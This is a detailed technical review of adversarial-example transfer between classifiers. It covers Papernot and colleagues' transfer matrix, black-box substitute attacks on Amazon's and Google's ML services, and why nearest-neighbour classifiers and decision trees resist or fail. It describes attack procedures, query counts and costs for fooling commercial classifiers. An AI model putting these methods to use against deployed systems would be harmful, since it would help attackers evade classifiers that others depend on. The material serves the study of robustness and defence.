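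Many of the images made by attacking the network did not fool the network itself. A low transfer rate from the network may therefore come from a weak attack rather than from a difference between its boundary and the target's. A stronger attack might overturn the finding that logistic regression is a better source than the network. It might not, though, because fooling the source more often doesn't always increase transfer. Wang and colleagues found that iterated FGSM fooled its source network almost every time but transferred less often than single-step FGSM.

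Much of the network's apparent resistance as a target may come from the choice of attack. No source fooled it more than 38.27% of the time, and even an attack with full knowledge of its weights did no better. An attack with many steps would probably have fooled it far more often, as the iterated attack did for Wang and colleagues. The network's column shows that it resists single large steps chosen on other models, not that it is robust in general.

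The first experiment also suggests that the network's place as the most resistant learner may depend on settings that happened to suit it. In that experiment, FGSM examples made on one network fooled another at least 49% of the time, more often than the network in the second experiment misread examples made on itself. The first experiment used a slightly larger perturbation budget (0.3 instead of 0.25) and trained each network on a fifth as many images. Papernot and colleagues don't separate the effects of these two changes, but either way the difference is large for such a small change in design.

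### Unequal changes

Papernot and colleagues matched the attacks by average change to make the rows comparable, but note that they could not match the tree's attack, whose perturbations were about eleven times smaller than the others by the L1 measure. If the tree's examples rarely fool other models, this may be because the change is small, because it touches only pixels that matter to that one tree, or both. The matrix doesn't show which explanation is right. One could test this by enlarging the tree's perturbations to 11.5% and trying them again, but the attack has no setting for size, and changing more pixels would require a rule for choosing them.

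Matching by L1 also left the other attacks unequally strong against their own source models. An $\varepsilon$ of 1.5 fooled nearly every SVM in the first experiment, but in the second the SVM's examples moved 5, more than three times as far. For FGSM on the network, $\varepsilon$ fell from 0.3 to 0.25. The SVM's examples therefore lay well past its own boundary, while most of the network's had not crossed its boundary. This favours the SVM over the network as a source.

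The matched attacks had roughly equal Euclidean lengths. If clipping left about 46% of the pixels moved by the full 0.25, an FGSM perturbation had a length of about 4.75, against 5 for the SVM before any clipping. Both come to a distortion of about 0.17 in the units of the 2013 table, where the largest distortion was 0.14. The 2016 matrix shows transfer at one fairly large perturbation size, and small changes in size can alter the ranking of the pairs.

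### Counting errors without a control

Papernot and colleagues define transfer by changed labels, but their matrices, according to the captions, count misclassified examples. The denominator must include examples that failed on the surrogate, although the phrase "adversarial samples produced to be misclassified by model i" could mean that they kept only the successful ones. If they had, the network would have misclassified 100% of its own examples, not 38.27%.

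This is acceptable, and Goodfellow argues for defining an adversarial example by the attacker's intention, since otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. But the rates then include errors that have nothing to do with a successful attack. The network's examples fooled the tree on at least 47.20% of the images and the network on 38.27%, so on at least 8.9% of the images the tree made a mistake where the network did not. The tree may misclassify some of these digits even when they are unaltered. On others, the change in brightness may have crossed one of the tree's thresholds regardless of the network's gradient.

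The effect of ordinary errors depends on the target. The logistic regression that Amazon's service trained on the same digits for Papernot and colleagues was 92.17% accurate, so about 8% of its ordinary digits would count as transferred before any attack. If the SVM had a similar error rate, counting changed labels would lower the 91.43% rate by at most about eight points, which would still leave strong transfer. The network's lowest rate, 0.82%, is about the error that a small convolutional network makes on unaltered MNIST digits, so transfer in that cell may well have been zero.

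Papernot and colleagues report no noise control for any of the models, but the 2013 table helps with the linear ones. In that table, noise with a distortion of 0.3, more than the 2016 attacks used, left the error of all three linear models below 23%. If the SVM behaves like the softmax classifiers of 2013, random damage can't explain its 91.43%. That figure is good evidence that two linear models trained by different methods share weaknesses.

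The tree has no such noise control, although it is the learner that noise is most likely to disrupt. Its rates of 47.20% to 89.29% are therefore best read as a measure of how badly altered pixels affect a single tree, with an unknown part due to transfer. Explaining why single trees are so fragile and nearest-neighbour classifiers are not would take evidence from other experiments.

### How far the result has been checked

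Papernot and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind for the matrix, so it doesn't show how much the rates would vary between training runs. Topcuoglu and Lunsford point out that MNIST is an easy dataset and recommend tests on others. Papernot and colleagues chose it because its images are small enough for all five learners to do reasonably well. The seven-layer network is small even by 2016 standards.

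No later study seems to have repeated the full matrix with the same five learners as both sources and targets. The surveys and lectures that cite it repeat or summarize the 2016 numbers. Most later work on transfer uses large image networks, where a single tree or a logistic regression on raw pixels would be too inaccurate to be a useful target. SecML's *Transferability of Evasion Attacks*, a tutorial for a software library, sets up a similar test on classical targets, including logistic regression, a nearest-neighbour classifier, a decision tree and a random forest. Its nearest-neighbour classifier uses 30 to 50 neighbours, whereas Papernot and colleagues used one.

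*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) reports a more careful test of one pair from the matrix, using 50 linear SVMs and 50 moderately sized networks, each trained on 10,000 random MNIST images. An iterated FGSM attack produced 50,000 examples from each group of models at every perturbation budget. The design improved on the 2016 experiment by using many models to average out accidents of training and by including random perturbations as a control. Both kinds of model were fairly robust to the random perturbations.

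The SVMs' examples fooled the networks only slightly more often than random perturbations did. This agrees with the network's resistance in 2016 and supports it more firmly, because the comparison with noise shows that the SVMs' directions themselves did little harm to the networks. In 2013, by contrast, examples made for a softmax classifier with a moderate weight penalty fooled two small sigmoid networks far more often than noise did. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the networks, attacks and linear models all differed. *A Geometric Perspective* suggests that transfer was weak because classifiers with more capacity, meaning those able to fit more complicated functions, seem to resist attacks better. The sigmoid networks of 2013 had less capacity than a convolutional network, which fits that explanation, but the SVM experiment didn't vary the networks' capacity,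 so it couldn't test it.

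## Attacks on Amazon's and Google's classifiers through trained substitutes

For the matrix of five learners, Papernot and colleagues trained surrogates and targets on the same 50,000 labelled digits. An outside attacker rarely has that much labelled data, but can often query the target and train a substitute on its answers. Such a substitute learns the target's judgements, including its mistakes, while an independently trained surrogate shares only the task. A high transfer rate from a substitute may therefore come partly from imitation and can't be read as a pure measure of transfer between separately trained models.

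Biggio and colleagues had already used this approach on a PDF detector, with 100 real files as queries. The attacks on commercial services needed far more labels, so the attackers generated most of their queries themselves.

### A network trained to imitate a network

The method comes from Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. The attacker collects about 100 images, asks the target to label them and trains a first substitute on the result. To get more training data, the attacker shifts every image $x$ slightly:

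$$x' = x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x F_{O(x)}(x)\right)$$

Here $O(x)$ is the target's label for $x$, $F_{O(x)}$ is the substitute's probability for that label, and $\lambda$ is the step size, set to 0.1. The attacker has the target label the shifted images, adds them to the training set, and trains a new substitute from scratch. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. Querying the target with random noise instead didn't work, probably because noise looks nothing like the images the target was trained on.

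Papernot and colleagues tested the substitute attack on MetaMind, an online service that trained deep networks for customers. They uploaded the 50,000 MNIST training images and 36 hours later had access to a network with 94.97% accuracy, whose design they couldn't see. They started one substitute from 150 MNIST test images and another from 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad. After six rounds, the substitutes' accuracy on ordinary digits was 81.20% and 67.00%. They then made FGSM examples from the 10,000 test images with a budget of 0.3. MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of those made on the first substitute and 78.72% of those made on the second.

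A substitute that misclassified a third of ordinary digits was therefore almost as useful to the attacker as one that misclassified a fifth. Similarly, in a test on traffic signs, examples from a substitute with 60.12% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from two substitutes with 71.42% accuracy.

The perturbation budget affected transfer more than the substitute's design did. Against a network trained for the experiment, adversarial examples from a substitute of the same design transferred at a rate of 22.35% with a budget of 0.25 and 85.22% with a budget of 0.5. At a budget of 0.4, nine substitute designs gave rates between 43.48% and 75.74%. The design that matched the target gave the highest rate, and removing all the convolutional layers reduced the rate most.

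To explain the transfer, the team compared the signs of the two models' loss gradients at each pixel of the test images. A chi-square test clearly rejected the hypothesis that the signs were independent, with scores between 61,403 and 88,813, compared with 596 for random signs. But the score did not predict how well examples transferred, since the substitute with the highest transfer rate had the lowest score of any substitute.

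Another of their experiments shows that a substitute can match a target's labels without being as resistant to attack. They trained a target on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15, a common defence, and attacked it with a budget of 0.3. Examples made on the target fooled it only 10.12% of the time. Examples made on a substitute fooled the target 38.54% of the time and the substitute 94.91% of the time. Attacking the target directly probably worked less well because the defence had made its gradients misleading near the training images. The substitute had ordinary gradients, so examples made on it were more effective. This advantage disappeared when they trained the target with a budget of 0.3, and only 1.31% of the substitute's examples fooled it.

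None of these tests separates the effect of imitating the target from ordinary transfer. One way to do so would be to train a second surrogate with each shifted image given the label of the image it came from, which needs no queries. The difference between the two surrogates' transfer rates would measure how much the target's answers contribute. Neither this study nor its successor reports this comparison.

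### Which targets a substitute can match

In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues extended the method to other kinds of model, as both targets and substitutes. They trained a target of each of the five kinds on all 50,000 digits and measured the match rate, the share of the 10,000 test images that the substitute and target labeled the same way.

They also changed the procedure in two ways. First, they reversed the sign of the step every three rounds. A positive step raises the substitute's confidence in an image's label, while a negative step moves the image back towards the decision boundary, as a weak attack would. Second, after the third round they shifted only 400 randomly chosen images per round, which cut the number of queries over ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600.

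| Substitute | Network target | Logistic regression target | SVM target | Tree target | Nearest-neighbour target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, original method | 78.01% | 82.17% | 79.68% | 62.75% | 81.83% |
| Network, alternating step | 89.28% | 89.16% | 83.79% | 61.10% | 85.67% |
| Network, alternating step, fewer queries | 82.90% | 83.33% | 77.22% | 48.62% | 82.46% |
| Logistic regression, original method | 64.93% | 72.00% | 71.56% | 38.44% | 70.74% |
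| Logistic regression, alternating step | 69.20% | 84.01% | 82.19% | 34.14% | 71.02% |
| Logistic regression, alternating step, fewer queries | 67.85% | 78.94% | 79.20% | 41.93% | 70.92% |
| SVM, original method | 11.98% | 11.97% | 79.80% | not reported | not reported |

With about 3,600 queries, neural network substitutes matched most target classifiers on 77% to 83% of the test images, but matched the decision tree on only about 48%. Papernot and colleagues suggest that the tree is hard to imitate because it is not differentiable, but neither is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which the same kind of substitute matched on 82.46% of images. The tree's labels may be harder to learn, because a shift of 0.1 in every pixel can move an image across several thresholds at once.

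The match rate is a weak measure of imitation when the target is accurate. A substitute that gets 80% of digits right will agree with a nearly perfect target on about 80% of them, even if it has learned nothing specific to that target. Agreement on the target's mistakes would be better evidence, but the study reports neither that nor how often the substitutes' adversarial examples fooled these five targets. The 48% match rate therefore doesn't show that a tree is safe from this attack, and in the matrix the tree was the easiest target to fool.

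The SVM substitutes matched the network and logistic regression targets on only about 12% of images, roughly what a model would score by always giving the same answer. The procedure for generating training images probably didn't suit the SVM. Linear boundaries can't explain the failure, since logistic regression substitutes matched the SVM target on 71.56% to 82.19% of images. A linear SVM and a logistic regression trained on ordinary digits also each classify about 90% correctly, so they must agree on at least about 80%. Papernot and colleagues recommended trying other procedures, and used only networks and logistic regressions against the commercial services.

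### The rates on the two services

Amazon and Google both offered services that trained a classifier on a customer's data and then classified new inputs on request. Papernot and colleagues uploaded the MNIST training digits to each service and attacked the resulting models, which were in their own accounts and not part of a product in use. Both models were about 92% accurate on the test digits (92.17% for Amazon's). Amazon's service also returned probabilities, but the attackers used only the labels.

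They started every substitute from 100 MNIST test images and then made FGSM examples from all 10,000 test images with a budget of 0.3. The rates below are the share of those examples that each service misclassified.

| Queries | Amazon, network substitute | Amazon, logistic regression substitute | Google, network substitute | Google, logistic regression substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
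| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000, with both changes to the method | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

After 800 queries, the logistic regression substitute did better on both services. After 6,400, the network substitute did better on both, though its lead on Amazon was 0.35 points, or 35 images. With the revised method and 2,000 queries, the logistic regression did better on both again, by about six points on Google. It also did better on Google with 2,000 queries than with 6,400. Papernot and colleagues report one substitute for each setting, so some of these differences may come from chance in training.

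The rates include images that the services would have misclassified without the attack, but excluding them changes little. Amazon's model misclassified 7.83% of the digits before the attack. Even if all of these stayed wrong, the 96.19% would include new errors on 88.36% of the images, which is 95.9% of those the model originally classified correctly. By the same calculation, Google's 88.94% becomes about 88%.

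The budget of 0.3 is a more serious qualification because it is larger than the 0.25 used in the matrix. Tests on a local network show that transfer can rise steeply with the budget, and there are no results for Amazon or Google at a smaller budget.

The study also has no noise control, but general damage to the images is unlikely to explain the highest misclassification rates. If the perturbations had only made the digits unreadable, about one in ten answers would still have been right by chance. Amazon's model was right on only 3.81% of the examples from the logistic regression substitute, and Google's was right on 2.83% of those from the network trained with 6,400 queries. The perturbations must have pushed these images away from their correct classes. This argument doesn't work for Google's results after 800 queries, where the model was still right on 11% to 16% of the images.

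### Why the simpler substitute did better on Amazon

According to Amazon, its service uses multinomial logistic regression when there are more than two classes. The logistic regression substitute was therefore the same kind of model as the target, which is how Papernot and colleagues explain its success.

Imitating the target seems to have contributed little to the transfer rate. The substitute's 96.19% is hardly higher than the 94% or more that Papernot and colleagues measured, at the same perturbation size, between logistic regressions with no access to one another's answers. The queries let the attacker reach this rate with 100 real images and no labels of their own. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives Amazon's price as $0.0001 per prediction, so 800 queries cost eight cents.

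Tramèr and colleagues attacked the same service, but to copy the model exactly. In a two-class logistic regression, the score $w \cdot x + b$ can be computed from the probability, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights $w$ and bias $b$, and $d + 1$ queries are enough to solve for a model with $d$ features. With $c$ classes, they used $c(d + 1)$ queries. On a small set of digit images, 650 queries were enough to build a copy that agreed with Amazon's model on every input they tested, which confirms that the model was a logistic regression.

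By this formula, recovering the weights of a model with ten classes and 784 pixels would take 7,850 queries, each returning probabilities. The substitute was trained on 800 labels, far too few for this, so it can only have roughly approximated Amazon's model. That is enough for transfer between linear models, which requires only modest agreement in the signs of their weights.

The network substitute's rate on Amazon rose from 87.44% to 96.78% between 800 and 6,400 queries, while the logistic regression's barely changed. The logistic regression's advantage was therefore mostly that it needed fewer labels, as one would expect of a model with far fewer weights. On the local logistic regression target, the network substitute had the higher match rate in all three versions of the method, so closer imitation doesn't explain the logistic regression's early lead. Later work on gradients gives another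 reason why simple surrogates transfer well.

Amazon's model may also have been less like the substitute than its name suggests. Tramèr and colleagues found that, by default, the service splits each numeric feature into bins and gives each bin its own weight, and Papernot and colleagues kept the default settings. If the service binned the pixels, the model's score changed in steps rather than in proportion to a pixel's brightness. The substitute worked on raw pixels, so its high transfer rate would then be a little more surprising. But the target's 92.17% accuracy is about what a plain logistic regression gets on MNIST, so the binning may have made little difference.

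The network substitute's results on Amazon bear most directly on transfer from deep networks to classical learners. A network trained on 100 real digits and shifted copies of them produced examples that Amazon's logistic regression misclassified 87% to 97% of the time. Random noise did far less harm to the linear classifiers tested in 2013, so most of these errors are probably due to the direction of the perturbation.

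### What Google's undisclosed model leaves open

Papernot and colleagues could not find out what kind of model Google had trained. Tramèr and colleagues also note that Google did not state its training algorithm and that the service chose the model type itself. From the model formats Google had announced it would support, they guessed that the choices included logistic regression, SVMs, neural networks and decision trees.

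The Google results therefore don't establish the direction of transfer. If Google's model was a logistic regression, the network substitute's rates of 84.50% to 97.17% measure transfer from a deep network to a classical learner. If it was a network, the logistic regression substitute's rates of 88.94% to 97.72% measure transfer the other way. The experiment does show cross-technique transfer, because the two substitutes were of different kinds and at least one must have differed in kind from Google's model.

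Some evidence suggests that Google's model was simple. Its 92% accuracy is typical of a linear classifier on MNIST, whereas even a small convolutional network gets about 99%. It also didn't benefit from a defence that can work on networks. Papernot and colleagues added their adversarial examples to the training digits and had Google train a new model, which was 91.25% accurate on ordinary digits. They then trained a new substitute network against it. The new model misclassified 94.2% of the adversarial examples made with this substitute after three rounds of queries, and 100% after six.

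They took the defence's failure as a sign that Google used a shallow model, but said they could not check. The failure is weak evidence, because Google's service only let them add the adversarial examples in bulk, while the version that protected the local network made new ones against the current model at every training step. Google shut the service down on April 30, 2018, so researchers can no longer query it to find out.

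## Why nearest-neighbour classifiers resist and single trees do not

In the 2016 matrix of transfer rates between learners, the nearest-neighbour classifier resisted adversarial examples made on other learners much better than the decision tree, which did worst of all. Neither learner has a gradient that an attacker can use directly, so the difference must lie in how they use the pixels.

### When a perturbation flips a nearest-neighbour decision

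Suppose a one-nearest-neighbour classifier labels an input $x$ correctly because its closest stored example, $s$, belongs to the same class. Let $o$ be the closest example of any other class. After a perturbation $\delta$, the input is closer to $o$ than to $s$ only if

$$\lVert x + \delta - o \rVert^2 < \lVert x + \delta - s \rVert^2$$

Expanding both sides produces the term $\lVert \delta \rVert^2$ on each, which cancels and leaves

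$$2\,\delta \cdot (o - s) > \lVert x - o \rVert^2 - \lVert x - s \rVert^2$$

The right side is the gap between the two squared distances before the attack. The left side depends only on the part of the perturbation that runs along the line from $s$ to $o$. A perturbation at right angles to that line, however long, adds the same amount to both squared distances, so it never changes which example is closer.

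Suppose $s$ is at a distance of 5 from the input, $o$ is at 7, and the two are 7.5 apart. The gap between the squared distances is then 49 − 25 = 24. A perturbation of length 4.75, roughly the length of the matched attacks in the 2016 matrix, gives a left side of 71.25 times the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the line from $s$ to $o$. The cosine must therefore exceed about 0.34, so the angle must be less than about 70 degrees. An attacker who knows both examples can move straight along the line, and then a length of 1.6 is enough.

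Random noise almost never meets this condition, because in 784 dimensions the cosine between a random direction and a given line is typically about 0.036, a ninth of the required value.

But 0.34 is not a high threshold in itself. A linear model with 784 weights of size 0.1 and a score of 3 changes its answer at a cosine of 0.23 under a perturbation of the same length. The important difference is that a linear model has one weight vector for all inputs, and other linear models trained on the same task learn similar weights. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, the direction $o - s$ depends on two particular stored images, so it changes from one input to the next. A surrogate will probably match only what many such pairs have in common, such as the difference between an average 4 and an average 9.

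FGSM is at a further disadvantage because it moves every pixel by the same amount, even where the two neighbours are identical. Suppose the neighbours differ by 0.6 on only 156 pixels, which puts them 7.5 apart, and the attack moves 361 pixels by 0.25, including all 156. Even if it moves all 156 in the right direction, the cosine between the perturbation and the difference between the neighbours is only 0.66. To get above 0.34, it must move about three quarters of them in the right direction.

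The condition is a simplification because it compares only one pair of examples. To change the label, $o$ must be closer to the perturbed input than every stored example of the correct class, which makes the attack harder. But any stored example of another class can take the place of $o$, which makes the attack easier.

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) gives a more general reason to expect resistance. The examples of a class usually vary in far fewer ways than there are input features, so they lie near a surface with few dimensions. Each stored example has a cell around it, the set of points closer to it than to any other example. When the examples cover the surface densely, the cells are short along the surface and long at right angles to it. An attack that moves an input mostly away from the surface therefore tends to keep it inside the same cell.

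One experiment used two classes arranged as concentric circles, with 1 to 500 dimensions perpendicular to the circles. Between 88% and 97% of FGSM perturbations made on networks were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle, depending on the number of dimensions. A nearest-neighbour classifier labelled almost all of the networks' adversarial examples correctly at every perturbation size tested. The neighbours $o$ and $s$ both lie in the plane of the circles, so movement perpendicular to that plane adds nothing to $\delta \cdot (o - s)$.

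The argument relies on dense examples, but handwritten digits are sparse in a space of 784 dimensions, so experiments are needed to determine whether nearest neighbours resist on them.

### Attacks through other models and attacks on the classifier itself

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also tested a nearest-neighbour classifier on MNIST, using iterated FGSM examples made on an ordinary network and on one that Mądry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples with a budget of 0.3. On the ordinary network's adversarial examples, the nearest-neighbour classifier was far more accurate than the network. On the adversarially trained network's examples, it did about as well as the network up to a budget of 0.3. At 0.5, it still classified 78% of the images correctly, while the network got every one wrong.

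A budget of 0.5 per pixel is enough to turn any digit into a uniform grey square. The classifier therefore can't withstand every change of that size, and the 78% shows only that the network's gradient didn't lead to the changes that would fool it. A direct attack confirmed this. At each step, it moved the input away from its nearest neighbours in the true class and towards those in other classes. This fooled the nearest-neighbour classifier but not the adversarially trained network. The altered images began to look like digits of the other class, as expected when images move along the lines between real digits. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell judged that most people would read one as an 8, but the network called it a 0 with a confidence of 0.91.

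*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) compared four attacks on a one-nearest-neighbour classifier. The datasets were a synthetic two-dimensional set, MNIST 1s and 7s, and physical measurements of abalone, a shellfish, used to classify the animals as older or younger. Two attacks used full knowledge of the stored data. One was a direct attack based on the closest stored example of the other class, and the other was FGSM on a smoothed copy of the classifier. The remaining two queried the target to train a substitute, which was a smoothed nearest-neighbour model in one attack and a neural network in the other.

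The direct attack lowered accuracy more than FGSM on the smoothed copy did. The substitutes trained by querying lowered it less than the attacks with full knowledge, and the network substitute lowered it less than the smoothed one. The condition above helps to explain this order. If only $s$ and $o$ carry weight in the smoothed copy's vote, and $o$ has a share $w$ of it, the gradient of the loss is $2w(o - s)$. This gradient points from $s$ towards $o$, which is the direction that matters under that condition, although FGSM keeps only the signs of its components. A network substitute learns the target's labels, but nothing makes its gradient depend on particular stored images.

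Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, measured how much these attacks miss. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier divides the input space into cells with flat sides, and a tree divides it into boxes. Their attack finds the point closest to the input in each region with a different label, then picks the closest of these points. For one nearest neighbour and a single tree, this search is exact, so no smaller perturbation can succeed. For three neighbours and forests, there are too many regions to search, so the attack searches only those that contain nearby training examples.

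The table gives their results for telling MNIST 1s from 7s, with each image reduced to 25 features by principal component analysis, a method that summarises many correlated features in a few. Each figure is the average perturbation needed to change the classifier's answer, measured by the largest change to any feature, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Target | Region search | Older attack with full knowledge | Attack by repeated queries | Smoothed substitute |
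|---|---|---|---|---|
| One nearest neighbour | 0.070 (exact) | 0.161 | 0.251 | 0.262 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 0.097 | 0.221 | 0.261 | 0.269 |
| Decision tree | 0.123 (exact) | 0.219 | 0.171 | none |
| Random forest | 0.250 | none | 0.250 | none |

The older attack on nearest neighbours moves the input towards nearby examples of the other class, and the older attack on the tree is the leaf search from 2016. To fool a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, perturbations made using the smoothed substitute had to be 3.7 times as large as the smallest that work. Across all nine datasets in the study, this ratio ranged from 1.5 to 6.4.

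Under exact attack, the tree needed a larger perturbation than the nearest-neighbour classifier on seven of the nine datasets, including this one. This reverses the 2016 result for transferred examples, where the tree was the more vulnerable of the two. The norm may favour the tree, since an attack on nearest neighbours can change every feature by the full budget, while an attack on a tree gains nothing from changing features off the decision path. The 25 summary features also differ from raw pixels. Even so, resisting transferred digits does not show that the nearest-neighbour classifier is robust in general.

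Yang and colleagues write that adversarial examples for parametric models, such as networks and linear classifiers, do not transfer to non-parametric models, among which they include nearest neighbours and trees. They cite the 2016 study, but its matrix supports this only for nearest neighbours.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, attacked nearest neighbours on the full 784 pixels and measured perturbations by Euclidean length. Their attack uses gradient descent to move the input closer to a few chosen examples of a wrong class than to nearby examples of the right one, updating the chosen examples as the input moves. Against a five-neighbour classifier trained on all of MNIST, successful perturbations averaged 2.19 in length, compared with 1.40 for an ordinary network and 2.83 for an adversarially trained one. Nearest neighbours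 were thus somewhat harder to fool than an ordinary network, but 2.19 is less than half the length of the matched attacks in the 2016 matrix.

In a test on 3s against 5s, with 1,000 training images of each, the exact attack on a single-nearest-neighbour classifier needed a perturbation of average length 2.48. If the boundary near a digit were flat, a perturbation of length 4.75 would need a cosine of at least 0.52 with the shortest route to the boundary in order to cross it. This is stricter than the 0.34 in the illustration, as expected when every stored image of the correct class counts.

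Weak attacks can make nearest-neighbour classifiers look more robust than they are. An earlier attack by Sitawarin and Wagner needed perturbations with an average length of 3.32 to fool the same five-neighbour classifier, and it failed on 3% of the images. By that measure, the classifier would have seemed harder to fool than the adversarially trained network.

The protection also depends on measuring distance between raw pixels. When Sitawarin and Wagner applied the same five-neighbour rule to the output of a network's last convolutional layer, accuracy rose from 96.71% to 99.10%, but the perturbation needed to fool the classifier fell from 2.19 to 1.52, close to the network's 1.40. Similarly, *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) found that a network's adversarial images lower the accuracy of nearest-neighbour classifiers that compare histograms of gradients.

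Theory gives no general reason to trust nearest neighbours either. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proved that if the number of neighbours stays fixed, the perturbation needed to change the answer where classes overlap shrinks to zero as the training set grows, because examples of both classes appear arbitrarily close to any input there. If the number of neighbours grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{dn \log n}$, for $d$ features and $n$ examples, robustness approaches that of the best possible classifier. For 784 pixels and 50,000 images, that is about 20,600 neighbours, or two fifths of the data, before any constant factor. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), also by Sitawarin and Wagner, cites a proof by Amsaleg and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, the robustness of nearest neighbours is related to the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent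 ways the examples vary.

### How a tree can fail without sharing any features

Each test in a decision tree compares one pixel $x_j$ with a threshold $t$, and its outcome changes whenever $\delta_j$ takes the pixel across $t$, regardless of the changes to the other 783 pixels. Random changes largely cancel out in the sums computed by a linear model or a nearest-neighbour classifier, but they cannot cancel in a tree because it never adds up changes across pixels.

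FGSM with a budget of 0.25 changes every pixel on the tree's path except black pixels it would darken and white pixels it would brighten. If the tree tests whether a pixel is brighter than 0.1, for example, the attack changes the outcome when it brightens a black pixel. Suppose an input passes through 12 tests on its way to a leaf, and each independently has a one in ten chance of changing its outcome. The input then stays on its path only 28% of the time. Otherwise it ends up in a different leaf, although some of those leaves will have the same label.

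A perturbation with random signs would cross many of the same thresholds. Much of the tree's error in 2016 may therefore come from changes large enough to cross thresholds in the pixels it tests, even if the tree and the surrogate share no features. Adversarial examples crafted against the tree itself are consistent with this, since they fooled it with an average change of about 1%, confined to pixels tested on a few branches.

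Perturbation size can't be the whole explanation. Examples from logistic regression fooled the tree on 87.42% of images, while those from the least effective source fooled it on 47.20%. That source was almost certainly one of the four whose attacks were matched for average perturbation size, because the tree's own attack continues until the tree's prediction changes. The 40-point gap is therefore between attacks of about the same average size, so either the direction of the perturbation or its spread over the pixels also matters.

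A noise control would help to separate these effects, but Papernot and colleagues report none, and random noise isn't among the attacks that Yang and colleagues compared on trees. The control could apply FGSM's changes to the same digits, but with the sign of each pixel's change chosen at random. If the tree's error were about 47% under this noise, examples from the least effective source would have done no more than random distortion, and up to 40 points of the error caused by logistic regression's examples would be due to the direction of their changes.

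Combining many trees should reduce this fragility, because one crossed threshold changes only the trees that test that pixel at that value. When Yang and colleagues ran the repeated-query attack on single trees and forests, it needed a larger perturbation for the forest on eight of nine datasets. On MNIST 1s and 7s, the perturbation was 0.250 for the forest and 0.171 for the tree. These attacks targeted the forest itself, so they don't show how it would fare against examples transferred from a network.

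### What a missing gradient does explain

Papernot and colleagues suggest that trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers are protected by their lack of a gradient. This fits the tests within each kind of learner, but not the tree's high error on examples made on other learners. A simpler explanation for the results within each kind is that the attacks were specific to the model they were made on. An attack on a tree changes only the pixels tested on a short route between two leaves, and another tree, trained on a different 10,000 images, may not test those pixels. An attack on a nearest-neighbour classifier depends on the images that classifier has stored, and another classifier of that kind has stored different ones. FGSM on a network or a logistic regression changes nearly every pixel, so it is much more likely to change a tree's prediction.

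The lack of a gradient makes these models' weaknesses harder to find. In Yang and colleagues' test on 1s and 7s, the 2016 attack on trees needed a perturbation 1.8 times as large as the exact attack did, and for one nearest neighbour, the attack using a smoothed substitute needed one 3.7 times as large. An attacker who relies on gradients or a rough search will therefore overestimate how robust such a model is.

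### The SecML results

The SecML tutorial tests how well adversarial examples transfer from a linear SVM, the surrogate, to six target classifiers, and it includes code to rerun the test. The data are synthetic points with two features, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, in three clusters that serve as the classes. The surrogate was trained on 1,000 points and the targets on another 1,000. The targets are a linear SVM, an SVM with an RBF kernel, a logistic regression, a 30-nearest-neighbour classifier, a tree of depth 3 and a forest of 30 trees. Before the attack, the tree and the forest each misclassified 1.2% of the 250 test points, and the other targets each misclassified 0.4%.

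The attack moves points a Euclidean distance of up to 0.4 towards one chosen class. The six targets then misclassified 65.87% of the points on average. Points already in the chosen class should stay correctly classified, so the error rate can hardly exceed two thirds. If exactly two thirds of the test points came from the other classes, even the most resistant target must have misclassified at least about 62% of all points, or more than nine in ten of those the attack could affect. Nearest neighbours therefore resisted little better than the tree on this test.

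This doesn't contradict the results on digits, because with only two features a perturbation can easily point in a harmful direction by chance. In two dimensions, a random direction has a cosine above 0.34 with a given direction about 39% of the time, whereas in 784 dimensions it almost never does. The surrogate's direction was also far from random, since it pointed towards a cluster that every target had learned to recognise. The tutorial confirms that examples can transfer to classifiers without gradients, but a test of nearest neighbours' resistance would need many more features and a network as the surrogate.

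## How close the boundaries of linear models and networks lie, and a dataset where transfer fails

The direction that fools a nearest-neighbour classifier changes from one input to the next, which gives it some protection. Linear models and networks don't depend on particular stored images in this way. If both learn nearly the same linear function, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, their decision boundaries should lie close together. The early experiments recorded only whether an adversarial example fooled the target, which also depends on the strength of the attack. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the distance between the boundaries in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They also built a dataset on which two accurate models are both easy to fool, but not with each other's adversarial examples.

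### Measuring along a line

Nobody can map a whole decision boundary in 784 dimensions, so Tramèr and colleagues measured it along straight lines. They started at a test input $x$, chose a second point $x'$ and moved from one towards the other in the direction

$$d = \frac{x' - x}{\lVert x' - x \rVert_2}$$

The minimum distance is how far they had to move, in steps of 0.05, before the model $f$ changed its answer:

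$$\text{MinDist}_d(f, x) = \min\{\varepsilon > 0 : f(x + \varepsilon d) \neq f(x)\}$$

The inter-boundary distance compares two models along the same line:

$$\text{InterDist}_d(f_1, f_2, x) = \left|\text{MinDist}_d(f_1, x) - \text{MinDist}_d(f_2, x)\right|$$

They used three kinds of line. In the legitimate direction, $x'$ is the nearest test input from another class. In the adversarial direction, $x'$ is an adversarial example made on $f_1$, the surrogate. In the random direction, $x'$ is drawn uniformly from all possible inputs that $f_1$ puts in a different class from $x$. For images, such an input looks like television static.

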